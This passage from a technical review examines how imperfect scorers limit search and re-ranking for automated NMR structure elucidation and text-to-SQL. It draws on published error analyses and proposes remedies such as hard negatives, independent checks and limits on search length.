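| CodeLlama-13B, prompted | 57.5 | 51.7 | 55.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained as a scorer | 61.5 | 51.7 | 56.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Same, with results of running the query | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| Perfect scorer | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |

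With the two weakest scorers, every method did worse than not searching. Correction or tree search beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin only with the perfect scorer.

Chen and colleagues also looked at 37 Spider questions that re-ranking got right and correction got wrong with the scorer in the third row. The scorer caused 29 of these errors. In 15 of those, correction found the right query but then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher. K-MSE keeps all its old answers, but that wouldn't prevent these errors, because it also returns whichever answer has the highest score.

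The 90% figure comes from one small model and one way of simulating errors, so it shouldn't be treated as a general rule. The tree in that experiment also held unfinished programs, whereas K-MSE's holds complete molecules. In other settings too, re-ranking probably becomes worthwhile well before tree search does as the scorer improves.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues still rely on these two studies when they warn that search guided by a weakly informative reward can get worse the longer it runs. They recommend re-ranking or a small vote instead. Where final answers can be checked reliably, they report gains of 10% to 40% over a single answer. They also note that learned process reward models still fall short of perfect verifiers, and that automatic methods for training them remain confined to narrow fields such as mathematics.

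Tree search also failed to help consistently in *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which gave models puzzles they could solve only by asking questions. Zhou and colleagues partly blamed unreliable verifiers. They tested *Tree of Thoughts* on models of GPT-4o's generation, with no trained process scorer.

The best recent counterevidence comes from mathematical proof. Nvidia's olympiad system optimised heavily against its judges, yet they overrated the final proofs by only about two points out of 42. A long search therefore doesn't have to fail if the verifier is good enough, but those judges had far more training for their task than K-MSE's scorer had for chemistry.

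### A chemistry ranking that got worse with more candidates

The decline also appears in structure elucidation. The model in *Pushing the limits of one-dimensional NMR spectroscopy for automated structure elucidation* proposes molecules from NMR spectra, and a separate branch predicts which of about 3,000 fragments the molecule contains. The proposals can be ranked by these fragment predictions or by the probability the model assigns to each proposal. The table gives percentages on simulated spectra.

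| Candidates | Right molecule among them | Ranked first by fragments | Ranked first by the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.1 | 42.2 | 47.0 |
| 30 | 64.3 | 37.9 | 48.6 |

When the list grew from five candidates to 30, it included the right molecule more often, but ranking by fragments picked that molecule less often. The larger list contained more wrong molecules that matched the predicted fragments better than the right one did. The test set had about 200,000 molecules, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

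When the model gave a fragment a probability above 90%, it was right 96.2% of the time. A scorer can therefore be accurate on each detail and still rank candidates less well as the list grows. Ranking by the model's own probability didn't show the same decline, so the harm depends on the scorer, and adding candidates doesn't always cause it.

### Whether a correlation of 0.53 can separate isomers

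Zhuang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between their scorer's scores and each molecule's similarity to the correct molecule. They report no test on isomers, so the estimates below are inferences, which assume that scores and similarities follow normal distributions.

Given two molecules drawn at random from the whole collection, a scorer with this correlation rates the better one higher with probability

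½ + arcsin(0.53)/π = 68%.

Using this scorer to pick the best of nine such molecules gives, on average, 53% of the improvement that a perfect scorer would give. That is enough to be useful, and it is consistent with K-MSE's large gains with weak language models.

Late in a search, the candidates may all be isomers that share most of their structure, which makes them harder to rank. A correlation of 0.53 implies that the scorer's errors are about 1.6 times as large as the differences in similarity across the whole collection. If the candidates for one spectrum differ only a third as much and the errors stay the same size, the correlation among those candidates falls to about 0.20, and the scorer picks the better of two only 57% of the time.

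This may be too pessimistic. Two isomers that share most of their structure probably share many of the scorer's errors too, and shared errors don't affect the ranking. With K-MSE, GPT-4o-mini's answers with the right formula were also exactly right far more often than before, so something in the system was helping to distinguish isomers. The fragments and critiques could account for part of that. But a scorer can track similarity quite well and still score a near miss higher than the right molecule.

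K-MSE's published results show no harm from the search. Accuracy rose with the number of rounds and then levelled off. I would not offer this reading to a laboratory as a guarantee, because results from a tree of nine answers are weak evidence about a tree of 900.

### From simulated to measured spectra

K-MSE's scorer was trained only on simulated spectra, and such a scorer may make more errors on measured ones. If the scorer in the opening example instead passed 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, 28% of the answers it passed would be right, down from 50%.

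The most extreme example is the structure-proposing model, whose accuracy fell to 0.0% on measured spectra, but that test had only 25 spectra. Further training on just 50 measured spectra partly restored its accuracy and left its results on simulated data almost unchanged. K-MSE's scorer would probably drop less, because it takes a list of peaks as input, which removes much of the difference between real and simulated data, whereas the structure-proposing model takes the whole proton trace from the instrument.

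Peak lists don't remove the problem entirely. In the AstraZeneca tests that started from the right molecule, peak matching alone ranked that molecule first about half as often with measured spectra as with simulated ones, even though the chemists had picked the measured peaks by hand. These tests are closer to K-MSE's situation because the program was scoring candidates rather than proposing them.

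MolPuzzle can't show how large the drop is for K-MSE, because its spectra are simulated and the scorer may do better on them by having learned the simulator's patterns. Measured data for a better test are scarce. A December 2025 search of one public database for proton and carbon spectra recorded under similar conditions found only 100 compounds.

### Ways to limit the damage

**Harder negative examples.** A scorer can train on the wrong answers that a search actually produces instead of random ones. Chen and colleagues did this with CodeLlama's faulty queries. Given a right and a wrong query, the trained scorer preferred the right one 69.7% of the time on Spider, up from 58.2%, and 62.1% on Bird, up from 49.4%. Re-ranking with that scorer still did slightly worse than a single answer. In chemistry, the equivalent is to train on isomers, as the developers of UltraNMR did.

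The search will then find new weaknesses, so the training may need repeating. Gao and colleagues derived that, in reinforcement learning, k rounds of training, each with a freshly trained scorer, would raise the final true score by βd ln k. They didn't test this, and the derivation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

**Independent checks.** In the opening example, a search could add a second scorer with the same error rates and accept only answers that pass both. If the two scorers' errors are independent, 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones out of 1,000 pass both, so 90% of the accepted answers are right. If the second scorer passes half of the wrong answers that the first accepted, 64% are right. If both scorers make the same mistakes, the second rejects none of the wrong answers that the first accepted.

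The experiments support this remedy best. In half of the 50 errors that Chen and colleagues examined, the scorer had preferred a query that wouldn't run. Rejecting such queries, and showing the scorer what the others returned, raised its accuracy on Bird from 49.4% to 79.6%. In K-MSE, a strict check of the molecular formula could reject candidates in the same way. It can't separate isomers, however, and the uninformative NMR scores in MACROS suggest that rechecking the same spectra may not either. A check against an infrared spectrum or a known starting material is more likely to make different mistakes from the scorer's.

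**Uncertainty estimates.** Several scorers could be trained from different random starting points, and any molecule they disagree on given a lower score. This should catch some unusual molecules that a single scorer overrates. But scorers trained on the same simulated spectra may agree on a wrong answer, and models' stated confidence has been a poor guide to correctness so far, as with DeepSeek-R1 in the AstraZeneca tests. Uncertainty estimates would be most useful for deciding when to return no answer, which the results on serious errors favour for hard problems.

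**Limits on search length.** Gao and colleagues and Stroebl and colleagues both found a point beyond which more optimisation did harm. Stopping early takes little effort and can avoid that harm, but it doesn't improve the scorer. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. This worked much like stopping early, and the true score was no better at a given distance from the original behaviour.

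The right limit on search rounds depends on the language model, the scorer and the difficulty of the molecules, so a laboratory would have to measure it. It could run the search on measured spectra of known compounds, record how often the top-ranked molecule is right after each round, and set the limit at the round where that rate stops rising. It can't find that round from the scores, because the highest score found so far never goes down.
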